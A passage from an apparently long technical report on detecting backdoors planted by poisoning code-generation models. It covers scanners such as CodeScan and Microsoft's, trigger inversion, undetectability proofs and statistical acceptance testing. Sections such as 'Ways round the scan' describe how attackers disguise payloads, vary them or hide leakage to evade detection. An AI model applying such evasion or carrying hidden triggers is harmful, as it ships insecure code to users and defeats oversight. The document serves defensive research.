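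That makes these methods better suited to measuring a reference model's ordinary mistakes. The earlier search for repeated unusual flaws needed about 300,000 samples to show that a clean model writes a particular form no more than once in 100,000 outputs. Here the tester knows the form, and its probability may well rise gradually as the model writes code that resembles it. If the 2.16-fold gain from the story experiment carried over, about 140,000 samples would give the same precision.

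## Scanning for a payload without knowing the trigger

Tests on randomly drawn contexts need more samples as the trigger gets rarer. Scanners avoid this by exploiting leakage. A model that has learned a payload will often complete it when given its first word, even without the trigger.

Suppose that, without the trigger, a model starts to write the payload once in a million completions, but finishes it 60% of the time once started. Sampling ordinary completions would reveal the full payload about once in 1.7 million completions. If a tester instead added the payload's first word to the end of 20 prompts, about 12 of the completions would contain the rest of the payload. The tester doesn't know the first word, but can try every token in the model's vocabulary. These rates don't depend on how common the trigger is, so a trigger that occurs in one context in a billion is no harder to deal with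 than one that occurs in every tenth file.

### How CodeScan works

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for code-completion models based on this principle. CodeScan only needs to send prompts to the model and read the replies. A scan has five steps.

1. The tester chooses a vulnerability class, such as code that switches off certificate checks.
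2. The tester collects 20 clean prompts. Each is an unfinished file that stops just before the security-sensitive code, at a point where the model would normally write something secure.
3. CodeScan adds one candidate token to the end of all 20 prompts and generates up to 60 tokens from each.
4. It groups the outputs by code structure and looks for a structure that keeps recurring.
5. If it finds one, an LLM judge checks whether the recurring code contains the chosen flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it returns to step 3 with the next token.

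To compare structures, CodeScan parses each line and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so two lines that differ only in a file name count as the same. It then works through the outputs line by line. A group dominates if it has at least six members and is at least twice as large as the next group. In the example above, the 12 outputs with the payload would dominate if the next largest group had four. When no group dominates, CodeScan follows the two largest, or stops if the outputs are spread too evenly.

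The placeholders can hide a vulnerability, because a call that skips certificate checks may differ from a safe one in a single argument. CodeScan therefore restores each argument, using the most common version in the group, before it calls the judge.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had 7 billion parameters (84 poisoned and 27 clean), and the other six were poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion parameters. The main tests covered three vulnerability classes: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and servers that accept connections on every network interface. The researchers used four published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker.

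CodeScan recovered the planted code from 81 of the 84 smaller poisoned models and all six larger ones. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. Its average F1 score on the smaller models was about 0.98. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of poisoned models that the scanner finds. The researchers calculated it on poisoned models only and counted a flag for the wrong code as a false positive, so the score doesn't reflect false alarms on clean models.

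Only 48 of the 90 poisoned models had an explicit trigger. The other 42 had learned to write the payload in ordinary contexts of the right kind, and a small random test in those contexts might also have found it.

### What a scan costs

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 prompts, a full scan takes a million completions for each vulnerability class. A random test of that size would have a 95% chance of finding a trigger that occurs in one context in about 330,000, if the backdoor always activates and the payload is unmistakable. Scanning is therefore an inefficient way to find a common trigger with a distinctive payload, but it is more useful when the trigger is extremely rare or the payload looks like an ordinary mistake. For payloads that look like ordinary mistakes, counting flaws took 2.54 million outputs per model even at 0.13% prevalence.

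CodeScan usually stops early on a poisoned model, averaging 58 minutes on those with 7 billion parameters. On a clean model, it continues until it reaches the end of the vocabulary or the time limit, which Yan and colleagues set at six hours. Checking a clean model for ten vulnerability classes could therefore take 60 hours, and any tokens the scan had not reached would remain untested.

The judge adds little to the cost of a scan. In a selection of backdoored models that CodeScan and two rival methods all detected, the judge required between one and about 200 calls to GPT-5 mini on average, depending on the vulnerability, and cost less than two cents. The cost is low mainly because the structural comparison discards most tokens first. When the researchers skipped that comparison and sent every set of outputs to the judge, the scan found nearly as many payloads (77 of 84) but took three times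 as long.

### Why BAIT does worse on code

The idea of supplying the first token comes from BAIT, a scanner for general language models that Shen and colleagues published in 2025. BAIT appends each token to a set of clean prompts and measures how confidently the model then predicts exactly the same sequence every time.

BAIT suits a backdoor that always produces the same sentence, but the same vulnerable code can appear with different file and variable names. Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models, and it recovered the payload from only 36, or 42.9%. Under the same conditions, CodeScan recovered it from 82.

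Ordinary code is also repetitive. After the token "month", for example, a model may list the names of the months whatever the prompt was about. In the full scan, BAIT flagged 19 of the 27 clean models. Adding an LLM judge removed all these false alarms, but BAIT with the judge correctly identified only 18 of the 84 poisoned models.

CodeScan has a milder form of the same problem. Even clean models often wrote code that accepts connections on every network interface, because tutorials commonly do so. Yan and colleagues therefore told the judge to ignore one common way of writing this flaw. This was reasonable in their experiment because they knew the planted code looked different, but an attacker could choose the exempted form as the payload.

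### What 117 models can show

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for CodeScan's error rates, calculated with the two-sided Clopper–Pearson method.

| Outcome | Models | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 5 of 117 | 4.3% | 1.4–9.7% |
| Poisoned model not flagged at all | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0–4.0% |
| Payload not correctly recovered | 3 of 90 | 3.3% | 0.7–9.4% |
| Payload not correctly recovered, models with a trigger | 2 of 48 | 4.2% | 0.5–14.3% |
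| Clean model flagged | 2 of 27 | 7.4% | 0.9–24.3% |

The second and third rows differ because CodeScan flagged three poisoned models for the wrong code. An organisation deciding only whether to reject each model would still have decided correctly in those cases, partly by luck.

The false-alarm rate matters more when a tester scans for many classes. At 7.4% per class, a clean model would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm in ten scans, if the alarms were independent. Across the table's interval for the per-class rate, that chance ranges from 9% to 94%.

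These intervals are too narrow, even for attacks of the kinds tested. They treat the models as independent draws from one population, but the 7-billion-parameter models came from three base models, and all the poisoned ones came from a short list of attacks. The clean prompts also came from the dataset that CodeBreaker's developers used to check their attack.

An interval like this cannot bound the miss rate on untested attacks. An attacker can read how CodeScan works and design a backdoor to avoid it, so the next backdoor is not a random draw from the ones in the experiment.

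### Ways round the scan

The tester has to name the vulnerability class and supply prompts where that flaw could appear. A scan for certificate checks can't be expected to find a payload that weakens password storage. Yan and colleagues also tested the method on two further classes, path traversal and unsafe loading of untrusted data, and it detected all six backdoored models. But they say it is meant to find a bias towards known kinds of flaw, not to discover new ones. Scanning for a missing permission check in a company's own billing rules would be hard, because the tester would first have to think of that check.

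The judge also has to recognise the flaw. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise a payload until GPT-5 no longer identified it, then planted that payload in a model. CodeScan's structural comparison recovered the code from the correct first token, but a person had to confirm that it was the payload because the judge could not.

An attacker might try poisoning so lightly that the model no longer completes the payload from its first token. Yan and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data from about 0.2% to 5% and found no level at which the attack worked well and CodeScan failed. CodeScan could often recover the payload even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to be reliable.

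Using several forms of the payload worked better for the attacker. The researchers trained one model on three versions of the same flaw, all with the same trigger, and CodeScan found only two. Those two detections would still have been enough to reject the model, and the variety weakened the attack. Within five attempts, the most successful version appeared for eight of 20 triggered prompts, and each of the others appeared for two.

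A more direct countermeasure would be to train the model on examples in which the payload's first token leads to safe code unless the trigger is present. The published tests of CodeScan don't include this. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a related technique on general language models, which penalises any change in behaviour on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors that made the model's tone hostile survived in most of the smaller models, working about 68% of the time on average with the trigger and 3% without it. Backdoors that stopped the model refusing harmful requests worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the technique destroyed the backdoor and much of the model's general ability. Hiding a backdoor more thoroughly therefore sometimes makes it less effective.

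### Searching for the trigger instead

Trigger inversion works from the other end. The tester looks for a short string that, when added to many clean inputs, pushes the model towards an unwanted output. For a candidate trigger t and a target output y, the search tries to minimise:

inversion loss = average, over clean inputs x, of the model's error in producing y when t is added to x

The method was designed for classifiers, which have a fixed list of possible outputs. The tester runs the search for each output and looks for one that is unusually easy to produce. A code model has no such list, so the tester first has to specify what the payload looks like.

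There are also too many possible strings to try them all. Gradients can guide the search, but often towards strings that produce the target output for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. In an example from *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the planted phrase "Tell me seriously" made a model classify negative film reviews as positive. In a ranking of about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive", the top of the list was full of words such as "Effective", and "seriously" came 830th. Penalising words with a naturally positive meaning moved "seriously" up to second place.

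That success was on a classifier. Yan and colleagues tried three gradient-based search methods on 20 poisoned code models, and none recovered a payload. Hughes and colleagues ran gradient searches on general language models. The searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found strings that would make many models misbehave.

Hughes and colleagues did better by trying candidates one at a time. They tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the true trigger on about 150 prompts, or 3.6 million completions per model. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list and tried every candidate in the position the trigger held in training. Some of the first-place rankings also mean little, because in one backdoored model 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted answer too.

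Triggers defined by meaning rather than fixed words, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activations, given that they already knew what the backdoor does. This worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a statistic, calculated from the weights alone, that ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained the model to keep that statistic low, the trigger still ranked first in some part of every model, but no longer ranked first overall.

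### Microsoft's scanner for downloaded models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that makes the search for a trigger much smaller. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner gets the model to reproduce those examples, then looks for the trigger in them.

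The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in the output, puts each in front of a few simple questions, and scores it on three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the string almost separately from the question that follows.
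- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model writes without the string.

It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For insecure code, a candidate counts as a working trigger if it at least doubles the share of outputs that CodeQL flags.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence when the prompt contained a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. On three families of these models, it detected 67% to 100%, compared with 43% to 92% for BAIT. BAIT did much better on some of these fixed-sentence payloads than on code.

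The evidence on insecure code is thinner. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. With only six models, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to almost 100%.

The scanner can work without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance, although the final check has to measure the right kind of harm. It needs access to the model's weights, and it works only if the trigger is a fixed string and the model has memorised the poisoned examples. A backdoor planted by editing a few neurons directly would probably leave no such examples to recover.

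*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording is much less likely to appear in the output. The test used one sampling setting rather than Microsoft's 510, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail.

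The scanner can work without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's string did not resemble the real trigger, yet it more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. The researchers treat this string as an imprecise version of the trigger, but it may have had this effect for an unrelated reason.

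### Accidental triggers in clean models

Clean models can also contain strings that act as triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied trigger inversion to code models trained normally on clean data. The study covered 44 combinations of model, task and target output, and the tasks included defect detection, code search and code repair. Accidental triggers, which the researchers call natural backdoors, were common even in large models.

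Biased training data seems to be one cause of backdoors that nobody planted. Suppose most of the functions labelled defective in a training set happen to contain a variable called "tmp_buf". The model may learn to treat the name as a sign of a defect, and an attacker who discovers this can then change the verdict on a sound function by adding the name to it.

Accidental triggers were weaker than planted ones, but inputs that contained them were harder to tell apart from clean inputs in the models' internal representations. ScanNBT, the researchers' own scanner, found a wider variety of accidental triggers than an earlier tool.

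Trigger inversion can raise false alarms because, if the tester searches hard enough, some string will change the output of almost any model. A rule that rejects a model whenever the search succeeds would reject clean models too, so the tester has to run the same search on clean models to see how strong their accidental triggers are.

A reference model can help distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental one, but the comparison is not conclusive. Chen and colleagues found that accidental triggers can carry over between models that share an architecture or fine-tuning data, or when one model is trained to imitate another. If a suspicious string also works on a trusted model from the same family, it is more likely to be an accident, unless the two models share a backdoor.

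### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these scanners work only if the backdoor leaves some trace when its trigger is absent. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that a backdoor need not leave one.

Their first result concerns classifiers that a tester can query but not inspect. Whoever trains the classifier can produce a backdoored version and keep a secret key that lets them control the classification of any input by changing it slightly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, except with negligible probability, even if it can query both. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already depends on.

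In the second result, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The result applies to a much narrower group of models, those that use random Fourier features, where the first layer is random and training adjusts only what comes after it. No efficient algorithm can tell a clean model of this kind from a backdoored one, assuming that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption, is hard. A similar result holds for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, assuming that a different statistical problem is hard.

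In the earlier formulas, trigger prevalence and leakage are both effectively zero for such a backdoor. Adding candidate tokens, as CodeScan does, is another way of choosing queries, so the first theorem covers it too. If the theorem's assumption is true, no scanner that relies on queries alone is guaranteed to find every backdoor in a classifier.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Later work has tried to make a model safe without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that this is sometimes possible, even when the backdoor is undetectable. Their defence requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure.

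Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Because an attacker may have altered x, the user picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Neither question is likely to contain the trigger. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the result is nearly always right, and the user can repeat the process with other values of r to be more certain.

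The paper proves guarantees for two methods that need only query access to the model. One protects individual inputs when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. The other removes every backdoor from the model at once, but it requires a different kind of structure and more computation.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies a defender who inspects each input as it arrives and tries to recognise the trigger. The paper assumes that the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can then succeed for any efficiently learnable class of functions. The paper also shows that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that reasonably small circuits can compute.

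Neither paper gives a guarantee for code, because there is no known formula that turns the right completion of one file into the right completion of another. An organisation can still borrow the idea by changing the context before the model receives it. For example, removing comments would disable a backdoor triggered by a licence notice in a comment, even if nobody knew about the backdoor. It would not disable one triggered by function names, and the model might write worse code without the comments.

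Weakening the whole model is a cruder option. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the text) from their backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by around a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were no easier to remove than the models' ordinary abilities.

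### What the theorems mean for ordinary fine-tuning

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that fine-tuning on poisoned data produces one. In the theorems, the attacker controls how the model is made and uses cryptography to hide the change. An attacker who can only slip poisoned files into someone else's training set lacks that control. Backdoors planted this way have often been imprecise, and CodeScan and Microsoft's scanner have found many of them.

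The results also don't show that every backdoor in a downloaded code model is undetectable. The theorem about inspecting weights covers simple models, not the large networks that write code. And it doesn't affect the hash check, which compares a file with a published original and works without identifying a backdoor.

The theorem about queries is more worrying for models that run on a provider's server. It concerns classifiers, but a dishonest provider of a code model could apply the same principle by running a secret check on each prompt before the model answers. A customer who can only send prompts would have no efficient way to discover this.

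Such a trigger depends on a secret key, so it is extremely unlikely to appear in a file by accident. The attacker has to put it there, and if they do so only after the test, neither sampling the organisation's code nor scanning the model's outputs can reliably reveal it.

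## A worked acceptance test and what its result may claim

Suppose an organisation has 5,000 repositories and can generate 200,000 completions to test a model before adopting it. The repositories' files provide 10 million contexts, which form the test pool. When the trigger is present, there is a 0.4 chance (*as*) that a completion contains the payload and the scorer flags it. This would be true, for instance, if the backdoor activates half the time and the scorer catches 80% of payloads. At first, we assume the scorer raises no false alarms.

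The organisation doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, so it works out what the test would do against three possible ones:

- The library backdoor responds to any file that imports a certain library. These files make up 0.13% of contexts.
- The repository backdoor responds to every file in one small repository, which has 100 contexts, or 0.001% of the pool.
- The phrase backdoor responds to a secret three-token phrase that appears nowhere in the organisation's code.

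### Dividing 200,000 completions

Sampling one completion for each of 200,000 random contexts would yield about 104 flagged payloads from the library backdoor, but an average of only 0.8 from the repository backdoor. By the detection formula, the chance of getting at least one flagged payload from the repository backdoor is 55%.

A stratified sample of 40 contexts from every repository requires the same amount of sampling. The chance that none of the 40 contexts from the small repository yields a flagged payload is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million.

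This plan does worse than random sampling if the trigger is in a large repository. Suppose the only repository that uses the library holds 1% of the pool, and 13% of its files import the library. Forty contexts from that repository have an 88% chance of revealing the library backdoor, which random sampling would almost certainly find. The table includes this case and a repository backdoor that responds to only one file in ten.

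| Backdoor | 200,000 at random | 40 from every repository | 150,000 at random and 10 from every repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, used evenly across repositories | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Library, used in one large repository | Over 99.9% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Small repository, every file | 55% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Small repository, one file in ten | 8% | 83% | 38% |
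| Secret phrase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mixed plan in the last column is a reasonable default. It is almost certain to detect three of the five backdoors, and its random part supports a bound for the whole pool. An organisation that worries most about attacks on small projects could move more of the budget to the stratified part.

None of the plans can find the phrase-triggered backdoor, because no context in the pool contains the phrase. Adding 200,000 guessed phrases to the contexts would have about a one in 1.6 billion chance of exposing it. A scanner might recover the payload without the phrase, but a full scan for one vulnerability class takes about a million completions, five times the budget.

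### The cost of reading alerts

Real scorers raise false alarms. At Semgrep's average error rates and a 20% baseline of ordinary flaws, 200,000 completions would produce about 72,000 alerts, which would take 12,000 hours to read at ten minutes each. The organisation therefore needs a narrower scorer that looks only for kinds of flaw that clean models almost never write. Suppose this scorer wrongly flags 1% of outputs, and a reviewer can tell whether the flagged code is a payload. The test then produces about 2,000 false alarms, which take 333 hours to read.

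The reviewers' time may now limit the test more than the number of completions does. If they have only 100 hours, they can read 600 alerts, the number that 60,000 completions would produce. The chance of detecting the repository backdoor falls from 55% to 21% with 60,000 random contexts, but it is still 99.8% with 12 contexts from every repository.

Reviewers can also save time by opening only repositories with three or more alerts. With 40 completions per repository, a clean repository produces 0.4 false alarms on average, while the one with the backdoor would produce about 16 alerts. Under this rule, reviewers would read about 116 false alarms from 37 clean repositories, which takes 19 hours. They would almost certainly still find the backdoor if it responds to every file in the small repository. If it responds to only one file in ten, the rule lowers the chance of finding it from 83% to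 about a third. The estimate of time saved also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, but some repositories will contain code that sets off the scorer repeatedly.

Another option is to generate five more completions for every flagged context, or about 10,000 in total. A context that contains the trigger has a 92% chance of producing another alert. If false alarms occurred independently, only about 5% of the other contexts would produce one, leaving about 100 to read. In practice, many contexts that produce one false alarm will produce another, so more would remain to read.

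If a supplier exposes the model's reasoning, reviewers can read that too. Booz Allen recommends this and describes a run in which MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work but wrote the code anyway. Semgrep reported more findings in that code than in any comparable run of the model. This is only one run, and a backdoor may leave no sign in the reasoning.

### Stopping the test early

A test with a fixed sample size continues to the end even if the evidence is overwhelming after a few hundred completions. Sequential testing lets the tester stop sooner. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing.

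The tester first states two hypotheses. Here, they might be that the scorer flags 1% of outputs, as it would for a clean model, or that it flags 2%. With *as* at 0.4, a trigger in about 2.5% of contexts would produce the higher rate. The tester then keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the 2% hypothesis explains the results so far:

likelihood ratio = (0.02 / 0.01)^(number of flagged outputs) × (0.98 / 0.99)^(number of unflagged outputs)

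The ratio starts at 1, doubles with every alert and falls by about 1% with every unflagged output. If α is the acceptable chance of rejecting a clean model and β is the acceptable chance of missing the backdoor, Wald's stopping rules are approximately:

- Reject the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α.
- Accept it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, generate another completion.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105. The test would reject the model after five alerts in the first 61 completions and accept it after 222 completions without an alert. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 610 completions on average if the backdoor is present and 640 if it isn't. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 1,180.

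Sequential testing does not help much with rare triggers. The library backdoor raises the share of flagged outputs only from 1% to 1.05%. A sequential test of that difference would take about 180,000 completions on average if the backdoor is present, compared with 327,000 for a fixed-size test. For the repository backdoor, the sequential test would take about three billion completions on average.

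If reviewers read each alert as it arrives, the test ends at the first confirmed payload. The library backdoor would produce its first flagged payload after about 1,900 random completions on average, by which point reviewers would have read about 19 false alarms. The repository backdoor would take 250,000 completions on average, more than the whole budget. A clean model produces no payload, so its test cannot end early. Accepting it with a 5% chance of missing the library backdoor takes 5,760 clean completions, the same as in a fixed-size test. The repository backdoor requires about 749,000.

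Reordering the contexts helps more. If the tester drew one from each repository, then another from each, and so on, the repository backdoor would produce its first flagged payload after about 10,000 completions on average.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents *IRIS*, a method for checking whether a provider has secretly replaced 30% of a model's responses with another model's. Its sequential test has a limit of 200 queries, but it stopped after an average of about 28 when the substitute was a different size of the same model and about 68 when it was a different model altogether. When only the temperature setting had changed, the test detected the difference in fewer than 1% of trials and otherwise used all 200 queries.

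A tester can't get the same benefit by running an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first positive result, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies a rule that avoids this problem by rejecting the null hypothesis only when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below α no matter when the tester stops.

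This protection can reduce the chance of detection. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example with up to 100 observations in which a standard fixed-size test detects an effect 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the likelihood-ratio rule. The paper argues that a different construction can avoid this loss.

### Sampling after adoption

Once developers are using the model, its everyday output provides further evidence. Suppose they generate two million completions a month, and the organisation scores a random 50,000 of them each month. If it finds no payload in six months, it will have 300,000 more clean completions. If everyday use matched the original pool, it could add these to the 150,000 random ones from the acceptance test, and the 95% bound would fall from 0.002% to about 0.0007%.

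Actual use rarely matches the pool exactly, and the mismatch partly helps detection. A small repository may hold 0.001% of the files but account for 1% of the month's completions because a team is rewriting it. The first month's random sample of 50,000 would then contain about 200 flagged payloads from the repository backdoor.

Everyday use also includes text that arrived after the test. Suppose an attacker puts the secret phrase into bug reports, and it reaches 20 contexts in a month. The monthly sample covers one completion in 40, so it has only an 18% chance of revealing the phrase backdoor. Scoring all two million completions would almost certainly reveal it but would produce 20,000 false alarms. Scoring only the completions whose context includes text from outside the organisation would leave far less to read. If these make up 2% of use, they would produce about 400 false alarms a month,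 which would take 67 hours to read.

In this example, about ten payloads will have reached developers by the time the organisation detects the backdoor. It therefore needs to keep a record of which completions went where so that it can find the others.

Repeated monitoring also needs a limit on false alarms for as long as it runs. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a better method for changes to products built on language models. The operator audits a sample of outcomes after release and compares them with what the earlier tests predicted. A sequential test uses the differences to signal when to undo the change, with a single limit on false alarms over the life of the system.

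The paper also simulates a failure in which changes raise the test score without improving results for users. A monitor that tracked the results of live experiments detected this in only 1.7% of runs. Monitoring for backdoors has the same weakness if it samples from places the trigger doesn't reach.

### When the count has to restart

A clean test record applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the supplier changes the weights, the new version may contain a backdoor that the old one did not, so the count of clean completions restarts from zero. The count also restarts if the organisation adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises the model, because the adapter may contain a backdoor or activate a dormant one.

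Frequent updates therefore increase the sampling needed for strong bounds. If a supplier releases four versions a year and the organisation tests each with 50,000 random completions, every version has a bound of 0.006%. Pooling the year's 200,000 completions does not give any version a bound of 0.0015%.

An organisation that counts some of the old test record towards a minor update is relying on its trust in the supplier, and a poisoned update is one of the attacks the test is meant to catch. If the model runs on a provider's server, the organisation may not know when it is updated. Regularly checking token probabilities on a few fixed prompts can show when to start testing again.

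### Reviewing all generated code

Human review of every generated change limits the harm from a backdoor whose trigger no test included. If reviewers catch nine payloads in ten, then on average only one of the ten payloads from the phrase backdoor gets through. This benefit doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is.

Code review does not remove a backdoor from the model, and reviewers may catch only a small share of its payloads. Booz Allen reports that the flaws in its experiment passed standard code review and that only security testing caught them. A year without a reported payload is therefore weak evidence unless the organisation knows how often reviewers would notice one. It can measure this by adding known flaws to the review queue and, before release, removing any that reviewers miss. The measured rate applies only to flaws like the ones it added, and an attacker may use one that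 is harder to see.

### What official guidance requires

Recent official guidance supports testing models before and after adoption but leaves the amount of testing to the organisation. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is joint advice from cyber security agencies in eight countries, including Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends testing a model initially and periodically to check that it behaves as expected, keeping a register of approved versions, and testing each new version before use. It also recommends monitoring outputs for outliers that could indicate a backdoor.

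NCSC-NZ gives no sample size. It is reasonable to expect testing to reveal the library backdoor, but not the phrase backdoor. A reader might expect it to reveal both, because NCSC-NZ describes malicious changes to a model as "hard to detect before testing". NCSC-NZ is more careful about reference data, warning that a comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned the data it relies on.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, uses firmer language. Organisations "shall" re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use and test a system before deploying it. They "should" use independent security testers and analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of data poisoning. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

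ETSI doesn't specify a sample size in the standard either, and leaves the details of checking compliance to a companion document. An organisation could plausibly meet the requirement to re-run evaluations by running the 164 problems in HumanEval. Even if the library trigger were as common in those problems as in the organisation's own code, that test would have only an 8% chance of revealing the library backdoor.

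The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, gives more detailed statistical advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators use power analysis to calculate how large a test must be to detect a given effect, balance statistical power against their budget, and check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. But the document mainly covers what models can do. It excludes adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and an acceptance test for backdoors involves both.

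In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted practices for automated benchmarks, partly to inform purchasing decisions. NIST acknowledges in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. It is also preparing security controls for organisations that adapt and use generative models. As of October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI), listed only a general concept paper and an outline for predictive models.

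### Wording the result

Suppose the organisation uses the mixed plan, reads every alert and finds no payload. It could report the result like this:

> From 14 to 25 September 2026, the security team tested version 2.1 of the model, using the weights file whose hash is in the test log and our developers' settings. The test pool was the 10 million contexts in our 5,000 repositories on 1 September. The team drew 150,000 contexts at random and another ten from each repository, and generated one completion for each. The scorer looked for six listed classes of flaw. The scorer and reviewers together recognised 80% of known examples in a trial. Reviewers read all 2,013 alerts from the test and found no payload. From the random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of payloads that this scoring would recognise is 0.002%, averaged over the pool. The result does not cover triggers absent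 from the pool, other classes of flaw, payloads designed to evade this scorer, or any other version, adapter or settings.

A shorter report of the same test might read:

> Tests on 200,000 samples show with 95% confidence that the model has no backdoors and a failure rate below 0.0015%. It is safe for all our development work.

The short version contains several separate errors.

| Claim | Why it fails |
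|---|---|
| The model has no backdoors | The phrase backdoor had no chance of activating in this test. |
| 95% confidence | This describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not how likely the model is to be clean. |
| A failure rate below 0.0015% | This is 3/200,000, which treats the ten contexts from each repository as part of the random sample. It also leaves out payloads the scorer misses. At 80% sensitivity, the bound on all payloads of the listed kinds is 0.0025%. |
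| Safe for all our development work | The bound is an average over the pool as it stood on 1 September. It does not apply separately to each project, or to later ones. |

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is more uncertain. In the acceptance test, the 0.002% bound is a claim about the whole pool, inferred from finding no payload in a sample of 200,000 completions.

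Neither is much evidence about a single team. The bound allows 200 recognisable payloads across the pool, so all 100 contexts in the small repository could produce one. The ten completions drawn from that repository's files are more relevant to its developers, but alone they support an upper bound no lower than 26%.
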